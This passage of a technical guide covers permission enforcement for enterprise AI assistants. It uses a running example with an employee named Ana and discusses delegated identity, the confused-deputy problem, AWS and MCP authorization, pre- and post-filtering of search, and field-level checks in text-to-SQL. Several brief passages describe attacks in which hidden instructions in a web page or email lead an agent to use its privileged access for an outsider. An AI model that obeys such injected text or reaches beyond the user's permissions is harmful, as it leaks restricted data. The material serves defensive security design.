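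With delegated permissions, the assistant presents proof that it is acting for Ana, and the store applies her permissions. The store needs no separate rules for the assistant, and any change to Ana's permissions applies to the assistant too. But she can open far more than any one question requires, and some of her access is probably left over from earlier jobs. When the assistant searches for an answer, it may well find an old folder that somebody forgot to close and that Ana might never come across herself. Delegation also needs a user, and nobody is logged in when the assistant prepares a report overnight.

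An agent can also have its own identity, so that the company can limit it, log its actions and switch it off separately. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of comments sent to NIST, lists Okta, Twilio and several other organisations that want agents to have unique, verifiable credentials. Thornton and colleagues seem to want the opposite, since the assistant in their design inherits the requester's permissions exactly and holds no credentials of its own.

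The two positions are compatible if the agent's identity serves only to recognise and restrict the agent, and gives it no right to open documents. An agent identity with broad reading rights is effectively a service account.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own wider rights for someone who has fewer. Suppose Ana asks what margin the company makes on Calder Foods. The assistant searches the finance folder through its own account. The file system checks the forecast's ACL for that account, finds it there and hands over the file. The check worked correctly, but it tested the assistant's rights when it should have tested Ana's.

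Ana did nothing wrong, and she may not realise that the answer came from a restricted document. In an older program, the user usually had to name the forbidden file, but an agent finds it for her. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious version of this problem, in which instructions hidden in a public web page or document mislead the agent into using its privileged access for an outsider.

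To avoid both versions, the harness needs to combine three sets of documents. Let U be the documents the user may read, A those the agent may read and T those the task calls for. The safe default is the intersection

allowed = U ∩ A ∩ T

so the agent may read a document only if it belongs to all three sets. We can derive this by leaving out each set in turn. Without U, Ana gets the forecast through the assistant. Without A, the administrator's ban on assistants reading legal files fails whenever a lawyer asks the question. Without T, a malicious email that reaches the assistant during a discount query can send it through everything Ana has ever had access to. In the notation used earlier for the retrieval function R, the extra argument p therefore has to identify the agent and the task as well as Ana.

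Suppose the administrator lets the assistant read 700,000 of the company's million documents and keeps it out of payroll, legal and personnel files. Ana may read 20,000 documents, and 18,000 of them are among the 700,000. The other 2,000 include her own pay slips and appraisals. The sales department has defined a task, "Calder Foods renewal", that covers 900 documents: price lists, discount policies and everything filed under Calder. Ana may read 640 of the 900, and the assistant may read 600 of those 640. Ana may not read the other 260, but the assistant's own permissions cover 240 of them, including the margin forecast.

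| What the harness enforces | Documents within reach | Of those, closed to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's permissions only (service account) | 700,000 | 682,000 |
| Agent and task | 840 | 240 |
| User's permissions only | 20,000 | 0 |
| User and agent | 18,000 | 0 |
| User, agent and task | 600 | 0 |

Restricting an agent to its task doesn't replace checking the user's permissions. The restriction in the second row cuts the documents the assistant can reach by more than 99%, but those that remain are the ones relevant to Ana's question, including the forecast.

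The intersection can exclude a document the agent needs. Suppose the email that moved Calder to tier A in June sits in a folder under the customer's old name, outside the 900. The assistant will then quote the wrong discount, and it can't discover the mistake. The harness should therefore be able to widen T when the agent asks, up to the 18,000 documents in both U and A, but it should never widen U or A at the agent's request.

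For an overnight report, the agent can use the recipient's permissions as U. If several people will read the report, U should contain only what all of them may read.

### Following Ana through AWS's design

*Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an engineering walkthrough from August 2026, shows how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would carry a user's identity through an agent. In its example, as with Ana and Ben, sales and finance employees share one assistant. The first steps are the same for every question.

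1. Ana logs in. The login service issues tokens, which are signed pieces of data that other services accept as proof of who she is. The tokens state that her department is sales.
2. The chat application sends her question to the agent's host along with the tokens. The host checks the signature, the expiry time, the issuer and the department, and rejects a bad token before any of the agent's code runs.
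3. The host issues another token that binds Ana's identity to the agent's, for use with AWS's own identity service.

When the data is in a database, the agent exchanges Ana's signed token for temporary credentials that last 900 seconds and include her department. The database's permission policy accepts these credentials only for records filed under that department. The agent's own account can't open the table at all, so a manipulated agent has no wider rights to misuse. Ana's company would need a finer rule, because she may read only her own region's correspondence. AWS says the pattern works with region or any other attribute, though the company would also have to file its records by region.

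AWS uses an on-behalf-of exchange for Salesforce, a customer database run by another company. AWS's identity service sends Ana's identity to Salesforce and gets back a token limited to her rights there, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules. The agent can't request a token in Ben's name. The exchange can also include an "actor token" to identify the party acting for Ana, but AWS's configuration sets this to "None". The sample code requests Ana's token with an empty list of scopes (the named kinds of access a token can allow), so the code doesn't limit the token to what the task needs.

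Access control is weakest for documents. The agent searches AWS's knowledge base through its own account, and its code adds a filter that restricts results to Ana's department. AWS acknowledges that this is "application-layer enforcement", because its permission system can't check the filter's contents. In the sample code, the program, not the model, writes the filter using the department in Ana's token, so an instruction that changes only the search query would leave the filter in place. A bug in the code could still remove the filter, and the agent's account can read both departments' documents. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate knowledge base for each department.

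AWS writes that in this design "the agent acts as an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper", which is true of the database and Salesforce but not of document search, the route most companies would set up first. There, the agent's code is still the gatekeeper, and AWS warns elsewhere in the walkthrough that filtering in application code creates a single point of failure. AWS reports no tests, so the walkthrough shows how such a system can work but not how well it resists attack.

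### What the standards settle so far

AWS's token exchange is part of OAuth, a set of standards that let a person authorise one service to use another without sharing her password. In the two other OAuth arrangements AWS describes, either the agent logs in as a service account and filters the results itself, or Ana approves access to each service in a browser window. Browser approval suits services that require her consent but is impractical for background work.

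Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced a revision with stricter authorization on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorization optional, and its rules cover only connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A server that communicates with the agent through standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, and in practice these may belong to whatever account somebody configured on the machine.

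If a server follows the rules, the agent's software must request a token for that server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to reject any token meant for another service and forbids it to pass on the agent's token. When the server needs data from another service, it must get a separate token. Without these rules, a calendar server could use Ana's calendar token to open the document store, if the store accepted it. Dissanayaka writes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) that the revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures into fixed requirements.

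MCP tokens limit access by scope, but a typical scope, "files:read", doesn't specify which files. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from the permissions vendor Permit.io, argues that each action therefore needs a further policy check. The vendor has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. Scopes can also accumulate. When an agent needs more access, its software is supposed to request the new scopes along with all the earlier ones, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. Over a long session, the agent may keep access that only its first task required. A harness that enforces T would request a fresh token for each task.

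Enterprise-managed authorization, an extension to the protocol, settles a conflict between Ana and the administrator. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that it gives the organisation's login service final control over which MCP servers people can use. Each server must still control which of its documents Ana may read.

NIST has so far published mostly questions on this topic. In its draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The proposed project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents and adds the results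 to the prompt, but covers agents that fetch further context as they work.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk by one of the paper's authors. The web page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a "potential" project and invites comments, so a company that wants a NIST guide to delegation for agents will have to wait.

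### Whether a model may judge permission

So far, ordinary software has made every access decision, using rules written in advance. Some researchers want a language model to make these decisions, or at least write the rules.

Much of this work uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. Each flow is described by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may properly share a diagnosis with a nurse who treats the patient, but sharing it with the patient's employer would break the norm. The theory doesn't supply these norms, so they have to come from elsewhere.

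Thornton and colleagues put a fixed gate between the model and the documents, whereas earlier systems often used a language model to judge whether an information flow was appropriate. The gate checks the requester's role, the context in which they hold it and the people they are responsible for against the document's permitted roles, sensitivity and subject. It blocks access unless every check passes. The wording of the request is not an input to the gate, so rephrasing the request cannot change the decision.

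They tested the gate on an invented clinic with 24 people and 105 documents, or 2,520 possible requests. The gate matched the written policy every time, which shows only that they had programmed it correctly. The policy allowed 259 requests. A rule based on role alone would have allowed another 367, in which the person had a permitted role but no responsibility for the patient.

The more important experiment used a language model instead of a human to label the documents. Across seven configurations of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the models chose the intended sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. With those labels, the gate approved 9 to 64 requests that the policy denied and refused 26 to 100 that the policy allowed.

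One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. That can't explain why the models' labels also varied between runs. When Thornton and colleagues had the models label the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. A majority vote didn't fix the problem. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote allowed 66 forbidden requests, more than any of its five individual runs. A document's text can show that it contains a diagnosis, but it usually doesn't include the clinic's decision about who may read it.

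Chain-of-Authorization trains the model itself to judge permissions. The prompt labels the user, the retrieved text and the tools with permissions. Before answering, the model must write out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and its decision. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on examples of matching, mismatched and missing permissions, and report a near-zero success rate for unauthorised attempts. The effect on permitted requests varied. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 89.49% to 86.13% on SQuAD, a reading test, and accuracy for Mistral 7B fell from 67.32% to 57.00% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

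The one advantage of this approach over a gate is that it can also cover what a model learned in training. A model fine-tuned on a company's finance reports may repeat them without opening a document, and no check on the document store can prevent that. The case for the approach is much weaker with retrieved text, because the forbidden passage may already be in the context window, with its label, when the model decides whether to use it. Any mistake can then become a leak. Text is hard to contain after a model has received it. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that stopped all verbatim copying of passages of 20 tokens, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Chain-of-Authorization also needs someone outside the model to label the documents and verify Ana's identity.

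*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI filter with a fixed rule, using descriptions of 603 spells from the game Dungeons & Dragons, where a wizard may read about some spells and a cleric about others. The AI filter uses a language model to judge both the query and the answer against a description of the user's role. The fixed rule checks for an exact match between the role and the document's tags. On 389 queries, the AI filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.83 and 0.89 depending on the model, while the fixed rule's was 0.93 to 0.94.

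Lorenzo and colleagues call their result close to traditional access control, but the combined score obscures an important difference in how many forbidden queries each system let through. Of the 389 queries, 261 should have been blocked. Recall was 0.91 for ARBITER with its best model and 0.98 for the static filter. The published figures fit together if recall is the share of those 261 queries that the system blocked. On that reading, ARBITER let through about 23 forbidden queries and the static filter about 5.

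Lorenzo and colleagues trace the static filter's few errors, about 7% of all test cases, to a search step that discarded relevant documents and to an answering model that already knew the game, so the rule itself didn't cause them. A model is much less likely to know a company's confidential contracts from its training. ARBITER is more convenient, because an administrator can describe a role in plain language without tagging every document, and can change it quickly.

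### The purpose of a task

The best reply to this is that fixed rules don't account for why someone wants a document. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete*, written by a co-founder of a security company, describes a hypothetical retailer's assistant with no access to personal details. When a manager asks which customers are likely to cancel, the assistant combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories to produce a list of specific people. Every read followed the rules, but the assistant still produced information the company had meant to keep from it. The article concludes that companies should govern intent as well as access.

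The criticism applies to Privacy Conductor, whose gate ignores the request, so a doctor responsible for a patient gets the same record for treatment as for idle curiosity. But a fixed rule can take purpose into account if someone other than the agent states it. Laws lists the purpose of a request among the attributes a policy should consider, and T in the intersection rule has the same function. Ana could choose "Calder Foods renewal" from a menu, or the sales system could attach that purpose when she opens the customer's file. If the model infers the purpose from the conversation, anyone whose text reaches the context window can influence that inference.

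A model can still help if it can only refuse access. If it flags a payroll file as irrelevant to a discount, the harness can leave the file out. The model's mistakes then can't open anything that the rules keep closed, but they can make the assistant much less useful. With GPT-5.4's labels, Thornton and colleagues' gate released only 9 forbidden requests but refused 100 of the 259 legitimate ones.

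Inference is harder to control. Ana may read Calder's order volumes and the prices it pays. If she can also open a supplier's cost sheet, the assistant can work out the margin without the forecast, and every read passes U, A and T. The company can prevent this by leaving cost sheets out of the renewal task, but first somebody in finance has to notice that the combination reveals the margin.

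## Enforce permissions inside search

The harness has identified Ana and the documents the assistant may use for her before her question reaches the search engine. But the engine ranks passages only by similarity, so the company has to add a permission check. The harness can remove forbidden passages after the search (post-filtering), or the store can exclude them before ranking (pre-filtering). The company can also build several indexes and let Ana search only those that hold documents she may read.

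The calculations below treat each document as a single passage. Unless they mention the task, they use the 20,000 documents that Ana may read.

### Post-filtering

OpenFGA's *rag authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission service, calls post-filtering the most common approach. For Ana's question about Calder Foods, it works like this:

1. The harness sends her question to the store, which ranks all 1,000,000 documents and returns the best matches.
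2. The harness asks the permission service which of the matches Ana may read. One request can cover many documents.
3. The harness drops the others and puts the rest in the context window.

Nobody has to rebuild the index, and the permission service can check each document against current permissions. But the store searches with broad access rights, and the harness handles forbidden text on almost every query. Many systems also use a second model, called a reranker, to improve the order of search results. If the reranker runs before the filter, it receives the margin forecast, and if an outside company hosts the reranker, the forecast is sent to that company. Logs and caches of raw search results cause the same problem.

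Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rohith Namboothiri in which this retrieve-then-filter pattern exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. A working filter that runs before the model keeps forbidden passages out of the context window, so the figure probably describes either search results before filtering or systems that checked permissions only after the model had read the text. In the first case, the figure isn't surprising, because almost any unfiltered top ten would include something Ana may not read.

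### How many candidates Ana needs

A correct post-filter can still leave Ana with nothing. Suppose permission is independent of relevance, so that every result has the same chance p = 0.02 of being one she may read. The top ten then contain, on average,

10 × 0.02 = 0.2 permitted documents

and the chance that they contain none at all is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The harness has to ask for more candidates. To collect ten permitted documents, it needs on average

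10 / 0.02 = 500 candidates

If the harness always fetches 500 candidates, it gets ten or more permitted documents only 54% of the time, because the number varies around ten from one query to the next. That number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which is used for counts of rare events. A Poisson count is at least ten with 95% probability when its mean is about 15.7, so to get ten permitted documents 95% of the time, the harness needs to fetch 15.7 / 0.02, or about 785 candidates. About 770 of them are documents Ana may not read.

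Whether a document matches a query is rarely independent of whether Ana may read it, though, and the connection can raise or lower the share of matches she may read. Ana mostly asks about sales, and the documents that answer sales questions are often ones that sales staff may read. She may read three of the eight passages that bear on the Calder discount, or 37.5%, far above 2%. If she may read 30% of the best matches, 33 candidates are enough on average. If she asks about margins, nearly all the best matches belong to finance. If she may read only one in a thousand, the harness needs 10,000 candidates, and a limit of 785 will usually leave her with one document or none.

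Permitted results also cluster, because permissions apply to whole documents while real search engines return passages. A single long finance report can fill a hundred places in the ranking, so the number of permitted results varies more than the Poisson formula assumes. A harness can handle all these cases by fetching candidates in batches until it has ten permitted ones, but queries will be slowest where Ana has the least access.

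### Pre-filtering

With pre-filtering, the harness sends the store the question and a condition based on Ana's permissions. The store ranks only the documents that meet the condition and returns the ten best. It still holds all million documents, but the harness and the model receive only permitted ones.

The condition can take two forms. In OpenFGA's version, the harness first retrieves the list of documents that the user may read and limits the search to that list. The list can be fully up to date, but at 16 bytes per document identifier, Ana's list would add 320 kilobytes to every query. The other form stores permission labels in the index and sends a short condition such as "department is sales and region is north". This form is much faster, but the labels are copies and may be out of date.

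Namboothiri calls the underlying principle Authorization-First Retrieval. Permission defines the set of candidates, and only then does the engine compare them with the query. He describes it as a property that many defences aim for without stating it formally. In symbols, if D is the whole store, D_p the part that principal p may read, and top_n the n best matches for the query, then

post-filtering returns top_n(D) ∩ D_p

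pre-filtering returns top_k(D_p)

Pre-filtering and post-filtering find the same ten documents if each document's score depends only on that document and the query, and if the harness checks enough of the ranking when post-filtering. The first ten permitted documents in the full ranking are also the ten best permitted documents. Pre-filtering is better when the harness would stop too soon, or when forbidden text would do harm before the filter removed it.

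*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) supports this with a large simulation. It generated 10,000 invented histories in which several people shared one assistant's memory, then compared retrieval methods on the same questions. With eight distracting items about other people in each history, the methods found these shares of the relevant items in their top five results:

| Method | Recall in top five |
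|---|---|
| No permission check | 0.674 |
| Each session's memory kept apart | 0.740 |
| Post-filtering of the top 20 | 0.972 |
| Permission check before ranking | 0.972 |

The post-filter performed as well as the earlier check in every history because eight distractors could not fill its 20 places. Ana would fare much worse, since a window of 20 would contain only 0.4 permitted documents on average.

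The permission checks also improved recall. Without a check, forbidden items displaced permitted ones from the top five, and 82% of the contexts contained at least one forbidden item. On one type of question, recall without a check fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as the number of distractors grew, but stayed at 0.974 for the methods that checked before ranking. The histories were synthetic and the engine matched words instead of embeddings, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other systems. Still, permission checks can improve retrieval quality when many people's material competes for a few places, contrary to the usual assumption that they reduce it.

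### Separate indexes

The company can also give each role its own index of only the documents that role may read. Ana's harness sends her question to the sales index, which holds nothing from finance, so the results need no filtering. AWS suggests a simple version of this, with one knowledge base per department. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol, reports that Amazon recommends separate indexes or filters to keep each client's documents apart in systems that serve several client organisations.

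When each method works as intended, the parts of the system see the following.

| Method | Store | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-filtering in the harness | Ranks all 1,000,000 documents | Receives forbidden documents and drops them | Permitted documents, perhaps too few |
| Pre-filtering in the store | Holds 1,000,000, ranks 20,000 | Receives permitted documents | Permitted documents |
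| Separate indexes | Searches only the indexes for Ana's roles | Receives permitted documents | Permitted documents |

Separate indexes use a lot of storage. If m roles may read a document, the company stores it m times. With 20 roles, 5,000 documents that everyone may read become 100,000 stored copies. Each edit to one of these documents requires 20 updates, and a missed update leaves one role with an outdated version.

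People also hold several roles at once. The harness can search the index for each of Ana's roles and merge the results, but this takes several searches per question. To answer with a single search, it needs an index for her exact combination of roles. Twenty roles allow 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 non-empty combinations, more than the company has documents. The harness needs indexes only for the combinations that employees hold, but a large company could still need thousands.

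In the *HoneyBee* experiments (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. An index per user or per combination of roles increased storage more than 50-fold but sped up queries by less than a factor of two.

Separate indexes also depend on the harness choosing the right one. If it sends Ana's question to the finance index by mistake, every result is one she isn't allowed to see, whereas a bug in a post-filter may let through a single document that the owner restricted. A few separate indexes for the most sensitive material, such as payroll and legal files, are easier to justify than one for every role.

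### Why filters upset fast vector search

HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), a common method of approximate vector search, links each vector to some of its near neighbours, typically 16. A search starts in a sparse top layer, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and repeats this in the denser layers below. In the bottom layer, it keeps a queue of the best candidates, perhaps 50 to 200 for a top-ten search. It finds good matches without comparing the query with most of the million vectors.

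A permission filter interferes with graph search whether it runs during the search or after it. If Ana may read 2% of the documents, a search that ignores permissions until the end finds, on average, only two documents she may read in its queue of 100. A search that refuses to pass through forbidden documents gets stuck. With 16 links per document, the average document has 0.32 permitted neighbours and 72% of documents have none, so the search has no path to the permitted documents in the index.

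The engine therefore has to walk through forbidden documents and keep a longer queue. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the extra work as an inflation factor λ, the number of documents in the index divided by the number of those that the role may read, rounded up. For Ana,

λ = 1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50

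so a queue of 100 has to grow to 5,000. Their model of the cost of a query is

cost = a log n + b e + c

where n is the size of the index, e the length of the queue, and a, b and c are constants that depend on the machine and the data. The term for the queue grows 50-fold. The same factor turns a request for ten results into a request for 500, which is the average from the candidate arithmetic and rests on the same assumption of independence.

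Specialised indexes reduce the problem. ACORN, for example, gives each vector more links so that enough remain after filtering. But post-filtering slows down as the permitted set shrinks, while an exact search of that set speeds up, so for a small set it may be better to skip the graph. The Calder renewal task leaves 600 documents, for which λ is 1,667 and the queue would need more than 166,000 places. Comparing the query with all 600 vectors takes far less work and can't miss a match.

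### Trading storage for speed

HoneyBee and the access-aware indexes of Han and colleagues are compromises between one shared index and one index per role. Both store extra copies of some documents to make searches faster, but only as many as the administrator has storage for.

Companies usually have tens or hundreds of roles but tens of thousands of users, and roles change less often than the people in them. HoneyBee relies on both facts. The administrator sets a limit on storage and a minimum recall. HoneyBee then divides the documents into partitions, some of which overlap, estimating how fast and complete searches would be under each possible division. When Ana asks a question, a lookup table gives the set of partitions that covers everything she may read and takes the least work to search. The system searches each partition, filters out any documents she may not read and merges the results.

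Zhong and colleagues report that HoneyBee answers queries up to six times faster than post-filtering over a single index, while using 1.4 times the storage. Keeping one index per role takes 27 times the storage. HoneyBee's partitions can still contain documents that Ana may not read, so search still needs the permission filter, though the filter has less work to do.

Han and colleagues divide the data more finely. Their methods, VEDA and its faster variant EffVEDA, first sort documents into blocks with exactly the same set of permitted roles, such as "sales only" or "sales and finance". They then copy or merge blocks to reduce search effort. Copying a block into another group uses extra storage, and they do it only if everyone who searches that group may read the copied documents. Merging two blocks uses no extra storage but may mix in documents that some role can't read. The program repeatedly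 chooses the operation that saves the most search effort for the storage it uses, until it reaches the storage limit or finds no more useful changes. It builds HNSW graphs for large groups and scans small ones document by document.

The search order saves more work. Suppose some of the documents Ana may read are in a group fully open to her, and the rest are in a group that also contains finance documents she may not read. The engine searches the open group first and finds ten documents, the tenth at a distance of 0.40 from the query. It then runs an ordinary search of the mixed group. If the tenth candidate there is at 0.55, a deeper search is unlikely to improve the results, so the engine stops. It uses the longer queue only if the candidates are close enough that a deeper search might improve the results.

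On three datasets, with each query coming from a single role, VEDA was 2.24 to 5.60 times faster than SIEVE, an earlier system that builds indexes for frequently used filters, and 8.69 to 42.61 times faster than HoneyBee. EffVEDA was 8.46 to 32.59 times faster than HoneyBee, and it divided a dataset of a million vectors in 2 to 4 seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA. VEDA's developers ran these comparisons with competing systems themselves. Multiplying the speedups by HoneyBee's sixfold gain would be misleading, because that gain was measured on different data against a different baseline.

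Neither design suits every user. Han and colleagues found that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient when someone may read a large part of the data, as a senior lawyer or an auditor could well do. They also assume that documents and roles stay fixed while the program builds the indexes. At Ana's company, staff change jobs and documents arrive daily, so the work of keeping the partitions correct could matter more than the speed of each query.

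### Letting the database run the check

Either the application or the database can apply the filter. If the application does it, every developer who writes a search has to remember to include it. With row-level security, an administrator attaches the rule to a table once, and the database applies it to every query on that table.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of applying permissions to search. In the split system, application code joined search results to separate permission data, while the other system kept documents, vectors and permissions in a single PostgreSQL database. Over 1,000 queries, the split system leaked another client's documents in 0.2% of cases, and the single database leaked none. In their review of defences, Liu and colleagues treat this result as evidence for enforcing permissions early.

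The direction of the result is plausible, but the number is weak evidence. A rate of 0.2% is two queries, and the leaks came from simulated filter bugs, so the rate depends on the choice of bugs. Budigi and Sirigiri also don't describe the queries. Leaks are much easier to find with a test designed to provoke them. *Securing the Agent* (2026), for instance, set up three invented departments with 100 documents each and sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another's material. It counted a leak whenever at least one forbidden passage came back.

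Budigi and Sirigiri's published query also weakens their claim that no one can forget the filter. It lists the client and the permitted users as ordinary search conditions, alongside the date and category. If a developer leaves out the condition on permitted users, the query returns all of the client's documents. Only a rule attached to the table itself prevents this, and only if the application connects through an account that the rule covers. PostgreSQL normally exempts a table's owner from its row-level rules, so an assistant that logs in as the owner would bypass them.

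Row-level security also doesn't guarantee that the filter runs before ranking. Zhong and colleagues used PostgreSQL's row-level security as their example of post-filtering, in which the vector index picks candidates and the database then removes the forbidden rows. This is better than filtering in the harness because the harness never receives the margin forecast, but Ana may still get too few results for the reasons above.

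In Budigi and Sirigiri's tests, filtered searches were faster when all the data was in one database than when the vectors were in a separate store. The median time for searches with a date filter was 0.75 milliseconds with one database and 9.63 milliseconds with the separate store, while unfiltered searches took the same time in both systems. The tests covered 50,000 documents and used PostgreSQL tables to imitate the separate store. Budigi and Sirigiri recommend a mixture of systems for collections of hundreds of millions of documents.

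### Late, missing and wrong labels

Whichever method the company chooses, an index that holds copies of permissions can only be as accurate as those copies. In the split system, Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's descriptive data and the matching update to its vector. That is negligible compared with the delay caused by nightly copying at Ana's company.

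The company can narrow the gap by combining methods. The store pre-filters with its copied labels and returns ten documents, and the harness then checks those ten against the current permissions before they enter the context window. Ten checks take little time, and they catch access withdrawn since the labels were last copied. They can't restore a document that Ana gained access to this morning, because the store has already left it out. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, also concludes that checking the user's identity only before retrieval is no longer enough.

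Some documents arrive in the index without a permission label. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of removing or altering these labels. When the system treated unlabelled documents as open, it let through 12.5% of the documents it should have withheld. When it treated them as closed, it let through none, and scores for ordinary answers were only slightly lower, ranging from 0.226 to 0.349 across the models, compared with 0.252 to 0.369. Wrong labels also let through 12.5%, and no default for unlabelled documents can prevent this, because the filter is correctly applying the label it has. Somebody has to compare labels with the owners' intentions, at least for a sample of sensitive documents.

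Compiled material also needs permission checks. Some systems store facts as a graph and follow links from one item to the next. A search might start at an email Ana is allowed to read, move to the record for Calder Foods and arrive at the margin forecast. Checking only her access to the email would not keep her from the forecast. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission at every link.

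### What a search can reveal without the text

A search can disclose a secret even if the forbidden document never reaches the model. If the assistant tells Ana that 14 documents discuss ending the Calder contract and that she can't open any of them, she has learned that ending the contract is under discussion. Titles in search results can also reveal this, as can a search box that completes "Calder" to "Calder termination". With post-filtering, the harness has a count of the documents it dropped, and the simplest precaution is never to pass that count to the model. The assistant should then give the same reply whether there are no matching documents or only ones Ana can't open.

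Hiding the existence of restricted documents makes it harder for people to request access to those they legitimately need. A company may reasonably let staff see that a payroll folder exists, since everyone already knows that, but hide the existence of takeover plans. The owner of the documents should decide, because the choice depends on what their existence reveals.

A shared index can also leak information indirectly through its ranking scores. BM25 gives extra weight to rare words, but it usually measures rarity across the whole collection, including documents the user can't read, so the scores of permitted documents depend slightly on forbidden ones. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that attackers can use ranking statistics and response times in widely used databases to recover hidden content. The permission checks in *Audience-Bound Persistent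 Memory* kept every forbidden item out of the model's context, but the paper acknowledges that its shared index has this weakness. Fixing it would require separate statistics for each audience, which separate indexes already have.

Separate indexes don't prevent leaks through the software that runs the model. Some providers save computation by caching intermediate results and reusing them when two requests begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* describes experiments in which researchers used this sharing to recover large parts of other users' queries. A company with very sensitive material needs to keep these caches separate too.

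### Three checks for a database

Many business questions can't be answered from a document. If Ana asks how many orders Calder Foods placed last quarter, the assistant writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database computes the answer. In *Beyond Document Retrieval*, Ahmed (2026) argues that document permissions are a poor model for such queries and distinguishes three checks.

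- **Entity:** may Ana see this customer? Calder is in her region, so she may.
- **Data scope:** may she use this source? She may use the sales orders but not the finance accounts.
- **Field:** may she see this attribute? In the orders table, she may see the price but not the cost.

If any one of these checks is missing, Ana could retrieve data she shouldn't see. Without the entity check, she could read the order prices of every customer in the country. Without the check on data scope, she could query the finance accounts about Calder. Without the field check, she could work out the margin on any Calder order by subtracting the cost from the price.

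Suppose Ana asks what Calder spent last quarter and what margin the company made on it, but she may see only the spending figure. Ahmed lists three options: refuse the whole question, answer the permitted part and explain the omission, or ask her to narrow the question. The second seems best here. Everyone knows that the company calculates margins, so telling Ana she can't see them reveals nothing new.

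To write the query, the assistant has to match "Calder" to a customer record. If the database also contains "Calder Foods, proposed acquisition", asking the user which one she means would reveal the plan. Ahmed therefore applies the user's permissions before the assistant displays any names. The assistant then uses the match if only one permitted record remains, asks if there are several, and stops if there are none.

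Ahmed tested a design with these checks on 21 questions, four roles and two invented data sources. The design never broke the policy, while a simple agent that translated each question into a query and ran it did so 7 times. On the questions both agents answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the checks did no visible harm to those answers. But the simple agent had no permission checks, so its failures were almost guaranteed. Both agents also started from the same correct reading of each question, so the test didn't cover interpreting the question, which is where a language model is most likely to go wrong.

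Instructions alone don't enforce field permissions well. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) presents PCC-SQL, which restricts a model's output so that its queries use only permitted columns. It was the only method tested that leaked nothing with every open-source model on both main benchmarks. One alternative, which made the model retry up to three times, also leaked nothing with one model on one benchmark, but mostly by refusing. It turned only 1.14% of avoidable refusals into permitted answers, 74 percentage points fewer than PCC-SQL with the same model. PCC-SQL's rate fell to 36.99% with a weaker model.

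A database permission that blocks Ana's account from reading the cost column also stops that leak, whatever query the model writes. The company should set this permission first, because it still holds if the model or the decoding software fails. PCC-SQL can also steer the model towards a query that the database will accept, so Ana gets an answer more often.

Totals and averages can reveal restricted data despite all three checks. Suppose Ana may see average margins for groups of customers but not any one customer's margin. If Calder is the only frozen-food customer in the north, the average for that group is Calder's margin. The company might require at least ten customers in a group, but Ana could still ask for the average of eleven customers, 12%, and then for the same group without Calder, 11.5%. If these are simple averages, Calder's margin is 11 × 12 − 10 × 11.5 = 17%. To prevent this,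 the company has to restrict which groups the assistant may compare, or offer only a fixed set of averages.

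## Restrict what the agent can open directly

If the permission filter works, a search for Calder's margin returns nothing from finance. But the assistant can still open the margin forecast directly, because the forecast is a spreadsheet in a shared folder it can access.

### One file, several tools

A search filter runs when the harness calls the search tool and at no other time. Suppose tool i can reach a set of documents R_i, and its own check removes a set F_i. Together, the tools give the agent

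reach = (R₁ − F₁) ∪ (R₂ − F₂) ∪ …

so a document is out of reach only if every tool that could open it also filters it. At Ana's company, the filtered search reaches only 18,000 documents, but the file tool works through the assistant's own account and filters nothing, so the agent can still reach all 700,000 that the account can open.

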